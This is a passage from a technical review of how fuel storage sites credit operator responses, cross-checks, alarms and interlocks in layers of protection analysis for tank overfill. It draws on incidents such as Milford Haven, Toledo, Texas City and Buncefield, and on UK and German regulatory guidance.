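- At Company E, the same operator apparently answered both alarms. The study multiplied them to get a PFD of 0.0085, but the reviewers thought that one of the two should not count. That leaves about 0.1, or roughly a twelfth of the protection claimed.
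- Company D had one operator monitoring the transfer and another watching the level at the tank. Both relied on the same gauge, as did the first protection layer. By multiplying these and other factors, the study concluded that excess fuel on a ship would start an overfill about once in 300 million years.

Company G double-counted in a different way. Its study divided the risk by five for staff training and by two for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Training should lower the operator's estimated error probability, so the analyst should already have allowed for it there. The reviewers would have removed both credits, which together made the accident look ten times rarer.

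#### Why the totals differed so much

The total frequency of initiating events ran from 0.000235 a year at Company A to 11.8 a year at Company B. These are 50,000 times apart, but part of the gap is real:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Ethanol | Petrol |
| Deliveries a year | 14, by ship | 192, by rail and pipeline |
| Source of human error probabilities | Table in the standard | HEART analysis |
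| Initiating events a year | 0.000235 | 11.8 |
| Initiating events per delivery | 0.000017 | 0.061 |

Company B had nearly 14 times as many deliveries, but its total is still about 3,600 times higher per delivery. Some of this difference is only in the accounting, because Company A included several human checks in its initiating events. Local conditions may explain more of it, since the HEART analysis appeared to take them into account. But both totals are hard to believe. Company A's total implies that an overfill would begin about once in 4,300 years. Company B's analysts expected somebody to miscalculate the free space in almost one delivery out of 20. If its two connected alarms together have a PFD of 0.1, the tank would overflow more than once a year, which the site would surely have noticed. Chambers and colleagues suspected that Company B's study was too pessimistic.

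The reviewers accepted the companies' descriptions without visiting the sites, so some of their criticisms may be mistaken. The poor numbers did not always lead to poor decisions. Eleven of the studies recommended a new or better SIL-rated system, which the reviewers thought sensible given the problems they had found.

### One ship delivery, recalculated

Company A's study shows how the multiplication goes wrong. One of its initiating events was a ship arriving with more ethanol than the tank could take. The analysts assumed 14 deliveries a year, a chance of 0.001 that the ship carried more than its documents stated, a chance of 0.001 that an outside inspector missed this, and a chance of 0.1 that the tank operator failed to notice during the transfer:

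$$14 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0000014 \text{ per year}$$

This is once in about 700,000 years. Now suppose there is moderate dependence between each failure and the one before it. The first 0.001 stays as it is, and THERP's equation raises the other two probabilities:

$$14 \times 0.001 \times \frac{1 + 6 \times 0.001}{7} \times \frac{1 + 6 \times 0.1}{7} \approx 0.00046 \text{ per year}$$

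The result is some 330 times higher. It depends heavily on the level of dependence:

| Dependence | Overfills started per year | Once in about |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0000014 | 700,000 years |
| Low | 0.00010 | 9,700 years |
| Moderate | 0.00046 | 2,200 years |
| High | 0.0039 | 260 years |
| Complete | 0.014 | 70 years |

Moderate dependence is an assumption, and one could argue for less because the ship's crew, the inspector and the tank operator probably have different employers and do different jobs. But an inspector who starts from the ship's documents may accept an error in them, and an operator who has seen the inspector's signature may expect no trouble. Even with low dependence, the event would happen at about 70 times the frequency claimed in the study.

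The effect on the whole study is smaller because this was its rarest initiating event. If moderate dependence also applies to the paired checks against connecting the wrong tank and against misjudging its capacity, the total rises from 0.000235 to about 0.0047 a year, a 20-fold increase.

Company A's study concluded that its operators and alarms were sufficient, with a fatal accident about once in 50 million years against a target of once in a million. Adding the dependence raises the frequency to about once in 6 million years, which still meets the target. But the study had also counted the site's small staff twice, first as a reason why nobody would be near the fire and again as a reason why nobody would die in it. Correcting this by assuming that anyone caught in the fire dies would also leave the target met if it were the only change. With both corrections, the frequency rises to about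 once in 600,000 years, and the site misses its target.

### The second review

HSE and its laboratory looked again after the Process Safety Leadership Group published its LOPA guidance in December 2009 and the sites submitted new studies. Chambers and Pearson (2011) report in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* that the supporting evidence had improved in some studies, but many of the old problems remained.

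In one study, two operators checked the level in a tank before a delivery. The first read the gauge, and the second confirmed the reading by dipping the tank (measuring the depth by hand). The analysts gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a one-in-a-million chance that both would fail. Chambers and Pearson object that two people who work together at the same site are unlikely to be independent. With moderate dependence, the chance that both fail is about one in 7,000.

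They also considered 0.001 optimistic for either operator. HSE's human factors specialists regard it as a very low error rate that needs strong evidence, such as a task analysis, audits and past performance. Here the figure came from a table in the standard, which gives generic data of unknown origin.

This check was better than many because a dip doesn't rely on the gauge, but it covered only the level. The first operator then used the confirmed level to calculate the free space and set the stopping point, and the check would not have caught a mistake in that arithmetic.

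Other studies took credit for checks that people made informally, or for a gauge alarm after the gauge had failed. One engineer said the company had always used its error probabilities but didn't know where they came from. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist among the participants.

Chambers and Pearson point out a less obvious form of double counting that can occur when analysts use a site's own records. If a depot has recorded few filling errors over ten years, its existing checks probably prevented others. An analyst who takes the error rate from those records and then reduces it to credit the same checks has counted them twice.

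### What a cross-check needs before it counts

The Process Safety Leadership Group lets an analyst claim credit for a cross-check only if a standard operating procedure formally requires it, the check is independent and effective, and the site keeps records that an auditor can examine. A field operator who occasionally looks at the tank may well prevent an accident, but the analyst can't claim credit for this habit because it could lapse without anyone deciding to change it. Operators' checks on their own work belong in their basic error probability, unless a detailed analysis supports a separate claim.

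Under *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the analyst has to explain why the checker would spot an error that the first person missed. The answer depends on the type of error. For an operator who has to open a valve, the Group considers three:

| Error | What the analyst asks | When the check earns no credit |
|---|---|---|
| The operator forgets the valve | What prompts the checker to come? | The checker waits to hear that the job is done |
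| The operator opens the wrong valve | How does the checker know which valve to look at? | The operator points it out, or both use the same wrong instruction |
| The operator opens the valve only partly | What can the checker see that the operator couldn't? | Nothing |

The second row is easy to overlook. A checker can honestly confirm that a valve is open without confirming that it is the right valve. The LOPA team should also find out whether the checker goes to look or just accepts the operator's word.

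The Group describes four levels of dependence, from low to complete, using the same names as THERP, but leaves a specialist to set the probabilities case by case. If there is doubt, or no suitable justification, the analyst should claim nothing.

An operator who knows that somebody will check the work may also take less care with it. THERP's equations don't cover this, because they change only the second person's error probability. Suppose the depot's operator makes two errors in a hundred instead of one once the check is in place. With a highly dependent checker, the chance that an error gets through is 0.02 × 0.505, or about 0.01, the same as before the depot introduced the check.

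In a sound check of the free space, the second person would dip the tank by hand without having seen the operator's answer, then calculate the free space separately and write it down before the two compared results. The analyst might then justify low dependence, which would reduce the operator's uncaught errors from 0.52 a year to one in about 32 years. If the second person only reads and signs the operator's sheet, the analyst should leave the figure at 0.52 a year.

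## Alarm overload, rare events and loss of attention

A timed drill tests an operator's response to one alarm, usually when nothing else is going wrong. Real alarms often come during an upset, when hundreds of others are sounding, or near the end of a long run of shifts. They may also come after years in which the automatic controls ran the process without the operator's help. Any of these conditions can raise the operator's probability of failure above the 0.1 assumed in the LOPA, and most of them leave traces in records the plant already keeps.

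### How many alarms an operator can handle

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, which leaves less than a minute for each. Bridges and colleagues set aside 5 or 10 minutes for the decision on a single alarm, so a response that passes the time test when its alarm occurs alone can easily fail it during a flood.

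Most plants take their limits from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and from IEC 62682 and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their limits for each operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | Over 2 |
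| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | Over 20 |
| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Stale alarms, such as those active for 24 hours | Under 5 (IEC and ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | Over 20 |
| Alarms that chatter on and off or flash up briefly | None | Over 5 |

Both documents now have newer editions, so a site should check its targets against them. The current international standard is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The fourth edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), still has separate benchmarks for the long-term average and for major upsets, and grades alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded.

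*White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs* (2018) traces the target of one alarm in ten minutes to a 1998 survey by Bransby and Jenkinson, which concluded that this rate was very likely to be acceptable. The target is a judgement about workload, so an analyst can't convert it into a probability that the operator misses an alarm.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and upset several of its units. Operators spent about five hours trying to steady the plant. Meanwhile, a distillation vessel was filling with liquid because its outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, a corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The accident injured 26 people and caused about £48 million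 of damage.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* reports that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE found that there were too many alarms with poor priorities, that the screens gave no overview of the process, and that the operators had no training for a long and stressful upset. An operator could have worked out that a valve was shut by comparing the flow into a vessel with the flow out, but would have had to collect the figures from different displays while the alarms kept coming. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

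### Twelve hours of alarms at Toledo

Almost three decades later, an alarm flood contributed to two deaths at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes the alarm flood in detail in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

On the morning of 20 September 2022, a fault at a relief valve forced an emergency shutdown of one unit, and the disturbance spread to other units. Over the next 12 hours, a console that normally had one operator recorded 3,712 alarms. In the evening, naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, overflowed into a drum in the fuel gas system. The drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10 p.m. and appeared in the colour for high priority. At 6:17, after some 55 alarms in seven minutes, an operator radioed colleagues outside to check the drum. The same delay at the petrol tank would use up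 all the time between the alarm and the overflow.

The outside operators began draining the drum by hand. Naphtha reached the ground, and at 6:46 the vapour caught fire and killed two brothers who worked there.

Six repeating alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 in the final 75 minutes. The most frequent signalled a high flow from the gas plant into the drum, which was a clue to the source of the overflow. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

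It is hard to say how much of the delay the alarm flood caused, because the refinery also had no written instructions for a high level in this drum. In a similar overflow in 2019, operators closed the feed valve before naphtha reached the furnaces and boilers, but the refinery added no new engineered safeguard afterwards.

A HAZOP team had also considered in 2019 what would happen if nobody drained the liquid from the drum. The team thought it reasonable to expect that somebody would detect the situation in time. It assumed the liquid would be a watery solution that doesn't burn, and didn't consider how anyone would drain naphtha safely.

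#### Why the monthly average looked healthy

The console had met the usual targets in several months of that year, and even on the day before the accident:

| Period | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| 19 September 2022 | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September 2022 | 254.50 | 68.75% |

A target of keeping a console in alarm flood for less than 1% of the time does little to prevent a day like the one at Toledo. One per cent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a console could be in flood for seven hours of a single shift and still meet the target. CSB therefore wants separate limits on the length and peak rate of each flood. The Toledo console reached 281 alarms in ten minutes. According to EEMUA's guidance, 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset are hard to cope with, and operators faced with more than 100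 are likely to stop using the alarm system.

The International Society of Automation, which publishes ISA-18.2, has agreed to add such limits. In May 2025 it had a plan and a timetable, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025).

### A false reading and tired operators at Texas City

Operators can also fail because too few alarms sound. The column that overfilled at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 had set off a high-level alarm at 3:05 a.m., ten hours before the explosion. From 7:30 a.m. its level indicator showed the liquid falling towards normal, while the real level was rising to 120 feet (37 metres) or more, as EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports. Several other alarms failed to sound. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

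For more than three hours of the start-up, a valve for draining liquid to storage stayed closed, contrary to the procedure. The flows into and out of the unit appeared on different screens, so the display did not make it obvious that liquid was going in and almost none was coming out.

The operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The CSB concluded that fatigue was one of the human factors behind the closed valve, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2007). *Was Fatigue a Root Cause of BP Texas City Explosion?* (Paradies, 2007) quotes a CSB investigator who explained that tired people can fix on one measurement, such as the apparently falling level, and ignore the rest.

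This is plausible, but it is an inference from the rosters, and a rested operator might have believed the same false reading. The connection between the long run of shifts and the start-up matters more to a LOPA analyst. The shifts resulted from the maintenance shutdown that preceded the start-up, and the column was most likely to overfill during start-up. A failure rate measured on rested operators during normal running would therefore have been wrong for this scenario.

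### Watching for something that rarely happens

Some HAZOP entries credit an operator with noticing a change on a screen before any alarm sounds. Norman Mackworth tested this kind of watching in an experiment published in 1948, after British radar operators had been missing submarines. People watched a pointer that moved round a plain dial in small steps, and pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

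Control-room work is more varied than Mackworth's task, and operators can get up, talk and look at other things. But his signals came far more often than a fault such as a gauge sticking once in ten years. An alarm removes most of the need for continuous watching, so the decline in attention matters mainly for safeguards without one, as at Buncefield, where the supervisors would have had to notice that a reading had stopped changing.

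Rarity itself also increases misses. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool:

| Share of images with a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When people search images for a tool that is almost never there, they get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared if people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many were hasty key presses. Later experiments with harder, baggage-like images still found extra misses when people could correct themselves.

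Evidence is mixed on whether trained professionals perform worse when the things they are looking for are rare. David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect in 2003 when they varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% in a laboratory. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe found a large effect in 2013, when they slipped test mammograms into a clinic's normal workload over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer. The clinic study is probably the better guide to real work, since radiologists read the images during their normal work and cancers were as rare as usual.

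An operator who answers an alarm isn't searching an image, so these percentages don't carry over to a PFD.

#### False alarms

In a control room, real alarms are often rare among many false ones. If the depot's high-level alarm sounds falsely once a month and the gauge sticks once in ten years, the operator hears about 120 false alarms for each real one. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people responded to an alarm roughly as often as it had proved true. An operator who did the same at the depot would ignore nearly every alarm. Trained staff with a firm instruction to close the valve should do much better, but each false alarm gives them a reason to check first, and there is no time for that with the petrol tank.

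MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that overwhelmed ship crews silence alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypass the circuits. Even the best response procedure then fails because the operator never gets the cue.

### Reliable automation and lost practice

People also watch a machine less closely when it usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed this in 1993 with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

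The last result suggests that people were capable of monitoring but gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which is usually sensible. The depot's operator would be in the same position if an automatic system normally stopped each transfer and the operator had three other tanks to look after.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper based largely on process control. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore has to watch a system that seldom fails, which people do badly, and take over in situations the designers didn't foresee, which is the hardest part of the job.

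Automation also removes the practice that would prepare the operator for this. Manual skills fade without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves largely by controlling it. Today's operators may still manage because they once ran the plant by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. The controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they reach their limit, so the operator takes over late, when the plant is already in a bad state. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training.

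The practice factor in Bridges and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. It is about 2.6 for an operator who does a task weekly and 27.5 for one who does it yearly. By this estimate, an operator who used to stop every transfer by hand and now does so once a year becomes about ten times more likely to fail.

#### Tests of Bainbridge's argument

Later research supports much of the argument, with some important exceptions. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, especially if it had been choosing or carrying out actions for them.

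Stephen Casner and colleagues also tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If operators are similar, a depot should worry more about whether they can tell which gauge is wrong than about whether they can still close a valve.

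The strongest contrary evidence comes from work close to process control. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that professional operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator did not show the expected trade-off between good routine performance and poor performance after a failure. They questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to such complex work. Reactor operators have long training and work in crews, so a well-staffed control room may avoid the worst of these effects, but the finding is less reassuring for a depot with one operator at night.

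### Why drills in calm conditions give an optimistic rate

The LOPA needs the failure rate at the moments when the plant actually needs the operator. If $q$ is the share of demands that arrive during an alarm flood, then

$$PFD = q \times p_{flood} + (1 - q) \times p_{calm}$$

Suppose an operator fails 5% of the time in calm conditions and 50% of the time in a flood, both invented figures. The console is in flood for 1% of the year. An analyst who assumes that demands are spread evenly over the year gets

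$$0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.05 \approx 0.055$$

This seems to justify the usual 0.1. But upsets cause both alarm floods and demands on the protection layers. If six demands in ten come during a flood, the result is

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.32$$

The operator is the same in both cases. With these figures, the PFD rises above 0.1 once about 11% of demands arrive during an alarm flood. If the careful team had bought a trip with a PFD of 0.0026, the tank would overflow 0.1 × 0.32 × 0.0026 = 0.000083 times a year. That is two-thirds more often than the company tolerates, even if the alarm equipment never failed.

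The value of $q$ depends on what starts the sequence. A gauge that sticks on a quiet night sets off few other alarms, so calm drills may be a fair test of the operator's response. A lightning strike that damages the same gauge could disturb half the site. The analyst should therefore consider what else will be happening in the control room during each initiating event, and give the alarm response less credit, or none, if the operator will have a great deal else to handle. Doubling the drill failure rate allows for the stress of answering one alarm, but was not meant to cover 55 alarms in seven minutes.

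### What to look for in plant records

HSE recommends monitoring the alarm rate, operators' acceptance and response times, their workload, standing alarms (which stay active as long as the condition lasts), and repeat or nuisance alarms. It also recommends asking operators whether the system is workable. A site that relies on a human response layer can combine these with its staffing and training records:

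| Problem | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm flood | Alarm log, in ten-minute periods | More than 10 alarms in a period, especially for hours at a time |
| Distrust of alarms | Alarm log | Alarms that repeat constantly, stand for days, or that operators keep suppressing |
| Slow response | Alarm log and valve positions | Time from alarm to action close to the maximum allowable response time |
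| Fatigue | Timesheets | Long runs of 12-hour shifts, particularly before a start-up |
| Over-trust | Fault and maintenance reports | The next shift or a technician finds faults that were visible on the screen |
| Lost practice | Training records and control-system log | Months since an operator last did the task by hand |

The alarm rate has to come from the log, because people underestimate it. On one large cruise ship, the engineering officers guessed 22 alarms an hour, but the average was 105, according to Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue*. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives a target limit of 12 an hour for each operator and calls for action above 18.

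Logged response times can also mislead. During an alarm flood, an operator may acknowledge a whole page of alarms just to silence them, and the log will show a fast response even if the operator has done nothing else. The time until the valve moves is a better measure. At Toledo, the useful interval was the seven minutes before the radio call, and the call only started the response.

The site should also sort the records by operating conditions before averaging them. For each alarm credited in the LOPA, it can look up the real activations and count the other alarms in the ten minutes before and after each one. The drill results are relevant if the alarm usually sounds alone, but if it usually comes with 50 others, the site has no evidence yet for the figure it is using.

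## Strengthening the operator's response or replacing it

A site that checks its records may find that the alarm it relies on usually sounds along with 50 others, or that the relief operators have never practised the response. The site should usually turn to retraining only after considering whether it can remove the hazard, make the operator's error physically impossible, or add an automatic trip. These remedies depend less on how well one person performs in difficult conditions, though they cost money and can also fail.

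### Removing the hazard

The petrol tank can overflow because the pipeline can deliver more than the tank holds. Road or rail tankers would instead deliver the petrol in limited batches. In *Buncefield failures aligned to the hierarchy of risk control* (2025), Brazier expects that this would make a spill much less likely and smaller, but would also bring transport accidents and pollution. Brazier also points out that fewer and smaller tanks would hold less fuel but might make an overfill more likely.

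Changing what equipment is made of can sometimes make an operator's error harmless. Bridges and colleagues describe a system that an operator has to pressurise with gas before letting in a very cold liquefied gas. If the operator opens the valve too early, the liquid boils and can chill the metal until it cracks. A metal that stays tough at that temperature removes the danger. Bridges and colleagues estimate that better materials make such accidents 100 to 10,000 times less likely. They give no price, but replacing pipes and vessels on an existing plant is likely to be expensive, and the hazard returns if a later repair uses the old material.

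### Devices that prevent the error

If the hazard has to stay, a device may be able to stop the operator from making the mistake. Bridges and colleagues list these, with the PFDs they would claim and, for some, a rough cost:

| Device | How it works | Claimed PFD | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing elbow | A movable pipe bend connects to only one of two lines at a time | 0.001 | Not given | Somebody adds another connection |
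| Captive key | A valve releases its key only in the safe position, and the next valve needs that key | 0.01 | $500 to $1,000 | Somebody copies the key |
| Unique connection | Each hose fits only the right pipe | 0.01 | Not given | Somebody uses an adaptor |
| Radio tags | A reader checks that hose and pipe match | 0.01 | $5,000 | Somebody bypasses the reader |
| Limit switch | A switch senses a valve's position and blocks the next step or shuts the plant down | 0.01 to 0.1 | $500 | A technician wires round the switch |
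| Interlock | A valve stays shut until a measurement, such as pressure, is in the right range | 0.01 to 0.1 | Not given | The sensor fails or somebody bypasses it |
| Coupled valves | Moving one valve also moves the other | 0.01 to 0.1 | Not given | The linkage fails |
| Spring-closing valve | The valve shuts when the operator lets go of the handle | Usually 0.1 | $200 to $1,000 | The operator ties the handle open |
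| Bar codes | A scanner checks that the operator visited each device in order | 0.1 to 1 | $100 to $300 | The operator scans the code but skips the step |

Bridges and colleagues warn of copied keys, bypassed limit switches and tied handles. The other failures in the last column are the most obvious ones.

A closed block valve makes a relief valve useless, but a captive key can solve this problem. The plant fits two relief valves side by side, each with its own block valve. Closing either block valve requires a key, which stays trapped in the valve until somebody opens it again. With only one key, a technician can't close both block valves at once. A spare key would defeat this safeguard, so Bridges and colleagues want only one person at the site to have access to the machine that makes the keys.

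Each device prevents only certain errors. At the depot, a key could make the operator close one tank's inlet before opening another's, but it couldn't ensure that the next tank had room. An interlock could do that by keeping the inlet shut unless a separate sensor showed enough space for the largest delivery the depot accepts. Neither would help if the gauge stuck halfway through a delivery.

Suppose that all of the operator's 0.52 errors a year come from misjudging the free space, and that the interlock has the worse of the claimed PFDs, 0.1. It lets through 0.052 errors a year. The stuck gauge adds 0.01 demands a year after the alarm response. If the interlock shares no equipment with the trip, the trip needs a PFD below

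$$\frac{0.0001}{0.052 + 0.01} \approx 0.0016$$

This is SIL 2, whereas without the interlock the depot needed SIL 3. If the interlock's PFD is 0.01, the trip needs a PFD below 0.0066, which is also SIL 2. The depot can therefore specify the trip without knowing which PFD is right for the interlock.

#### Where the PFDs come from

In other cases the exact value will matter, and the evidence for these PFDs is thin. They are practitioners' values, and Bridges and colleagues give no failure counts for any of the devices. Johnson and Vis (2022), in *Understanding Section 5, Data Table 5.35*, cite the 2015 CCPS guideline and say that captive keys can easily earn two credits in LOPA, which means a PFD of 0.01. But Johnson and Vis work for Sofis, which sells key interlocks, and Bridges helped draft the guideline, so the agreement may reflect a single judgement.

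A site could collect its own data by attempting the forbidden operation a few hundred times. These tests would reveal a worn lock but not a spare key kept in someone's drawer.

Brazier ranks key interlocks much lower than their claimed PFD suggests. Brazier's list of controls, ordered from most to least effective, classes a valve sequence enforced by keys as an administrative control with engineered support, below both an automatic trip and a highly managed alarm. This ranking seems too harsh for a site that controls its keys strictly, because the interlock prevents the error, whereas the alarm needs somebody to respond in time. It is about right for a site where supervisors keep spare keys to save time.

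### Automatic trips

A trip acts without the operator. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* describes a simple version for a new tank, with a high-level sensor separate from the gauge, a logic solver, and a valve that closes if it loses power. This should meet SIL 1 and may meet SIL 2. The Process Safety Leadership Group prefers a sensor that reads the level continuously over a switch. The site can then compare the sensor's reading with the gauge's and sound an alarm when the two disagree, which would reveal a stuck gauge long before the tank was full.

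The site also has to pay for testing throughout the trip's life, preferably by putting real liquid on the sensor and letting the valve close. A valve that closes too quickly can cause a pressure surge that damages pipes or the flexible hoses from a ship, so some sites need further work before they can fit a trip safely.

These costs are small compared with the cost of a major explosion. Marsh (2026), in *Gasoline Storage Tank Overfilled*, puts the cost of Buncefield at £894 million. If one overflow in ten caused that much damage, a trip that cut overflows from 0.01 to 0.0001 a year would prevent about £885,000 of damage a year on average.

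#### How trips fail

A trip still depends on people, mainly those who install, test and repair it. After the missing padlock disabled the switch at Buncefield, HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* told other sites to check similar switches at once, and HSE extended the warning to more types of switch in 2010. In *Buncefield – Reflections from a regulator*, Vernon (2025) recalls inspecting one of these switches on a surviving tank owned by the same company. It also lacked a padlock, although every switch on another company's neighbouring tanks had one.

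Other trips have failed because of their design. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol vapour recovery unit whose overfill protection was not independent of the control system. When the control system failed, the protection failed too, and petrol escaped. The Loss Prevention Bulletin warns that an overfill device on a different electrical circuit from the pumps and valves can be without power while they still work. It cites a 2006 accident in Germany in which an underground ethanol tank overflowed.

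A maintenance error can easily add more to a trip's PFD than hardware faults do. Suppose the equipment alone has a PFD of 0.005, and after one test in a hundred the technician leaves the trip switched off until the next test. The trip is then unavailable for another 1% of the time, which raises its PFD to about 0.015 and lowers it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. More frequent tests would find broken parts sooner but wouldn't reduce this error, because every test is another opportunity to make it. An alarm that stays on while the trip is off would help more.

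The Process Safety Leadership Group says nobody should override a trip while a tank is filling. If a site decides it must, somebody with authority has to approve the override and set a time limit, and each shift has to tell the next about it.

### How the rules changed after Buncefield

Before Buncefield, overfill protection at British fuel depots ranged from simple manual systems to fully automatic ones. In 2007 the official investigation board recommended automatic protection that was physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. The COMAH Competent Authority, the regulator, went further in its draft *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008). It wanted a fully automatic system of at least SIL 1, to avoid common-cause failures from human error. It expected existing sites to comply by the end of 2011, with more time for sites where a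 trip could cause a dangerous pressure surge.

The final guidance, which the Process Safety Leadership Group published in 2009, is slightly softer. It covers petrol tanks with walls over 5 metres high that fill at more than 100 cubic metres an hour, so it would easily include the depot's tank. Protection must reach at least SIL 1 and should "preferably be automatic" and separate from the gauge. A site may use another arrangement if it can show that an automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere and that the alternative protects equally well. If the alternative includes an operator, the site must show that the person will be available and reliable, and must keep auditing this.

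The guidance isn't law, but a company that follows it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. The guidance also requires the receiving site to have ultimate control over filling, through its own systems and valves. At Buncefield, the operators had no direct control over two of the three pipelines and would normally have had to telephone another site to stop the flow.

*PSLG Other Products In Scope* (2025), from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), deals with liquids other than petrol. HSE has also updated its general guide, *The storage of flammable liquids in tanks*, to match the Buncefield recommendations.

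#### Germany

German depots usually receive fuel by barge, road or rail, so fewer of them depend on a long pipeline. Hailwood (2025), in *The German response to the tank fires and explosions in Buncefield*, explains that they can still overfill a tank whenever a delivery is larger than the free space. The Commission for Plant Safety, which advises the federal government, therefore reviewed the rules and published its final recommendations in 2009:

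- The protection has to stop filling early enough to prevent an overflow and sound an alarm, and operators should get a warning before that point.
- It must be highly reliable, either because it has duplicate parts or because it monitors itself for faults.
- If the gauge, the overfill protection or a relevant valve develops a fault, the site must find out quickly and stop filling or not start.
- The pump must switch off when the inlet valve closes.
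- Safety equipment needs a backup power supply unless it moves to a safe state when the power fails.

Hailwood concludes that these criteria effectively rule out mechanical switches like the one at Buncefield. The commission cannot enforce them, but German law requires companies to keep up with the state of the art in safety technology, and the authorities of the federal states oversee this. LANUK (2008), the environment agency of North Rhine-Westphalia, already listed an approved overfill device with an alarm and automatic pump shut-off among the measures for large flat-bottomed tanks. The German commission therefore mainly specified what a good automatic system should do, while the British regulators also had to move sites away from relying on operator response.

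### The case for and against keeping a person

Companies disagree about how much protection an operator provides. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies allow no credit for alarms in LOPA, while others allow a risk reduction factor of 100. The higher figure conflicts with British guidance and with the cap that Bridges and colleagues apply.

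The main argument against human response layers is that they are not independent, since tiredness or a bad handover can spoil the transfer, the cross-check and the alarm response on the same night. Brazier reports that EEMUA advises avoiding highly managed alarms wherever possible and automating critical actions with reliable systems instead.

Bridges and colleagues reply that instruments fail too, and that many organisations are prejudiced against people. They argue that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Shutting down and restarting a plant is dangerous, and Bridges and Bridges estimate that recommendations for abnormal operations usually provide 80% of the risk reduction from a hazard study.

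Some invented figures can show when that argument is strong enough. Suppose a plant has one real demand in ten years. An operator fails once in ten demands and a trip once in a hundred, so replacing the operator with the trip prevents

$$0.1 \times (0.1 - 0.01) = 0.009 \text{ accidents a year}$$

If the trip also shuts the plant down needlessly once in five years, 4.5% of the restarts would have to end in an equally serious accident to cancel this benefit. No plant could tolerate restarts that dangerous, so the trip is clearly better. But if real demands come once in a hundred years and false shutdowns once a year, the benefit is cancelled if about one restart in 1,100 ends in such an accident, which is at least conceivable on a complex unit.

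The argument for relying on the operator is weak at the petrol depot, because a false trip does little more than delay a delivery if the valve closes slowly enough.

Many plants can keep both the alarm and the trip, with the alarm set lower, as at the petrol tank. On a continuous unit, the operator could use the time between them to correct the problem and avoid a shutdown. The trip still acts if the operator is wrong or too slow.

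### Keeping a human response in working order

A site that keeps the operator as a protection layer has to maintain the response much as it would maintain a trip. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that such a response works nine times out of ten, starting with whether the instrument is in good order. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity* requires competent staff, a clear specification, periodic inspection and testing, and control of changes, even for functions below SIL 1.

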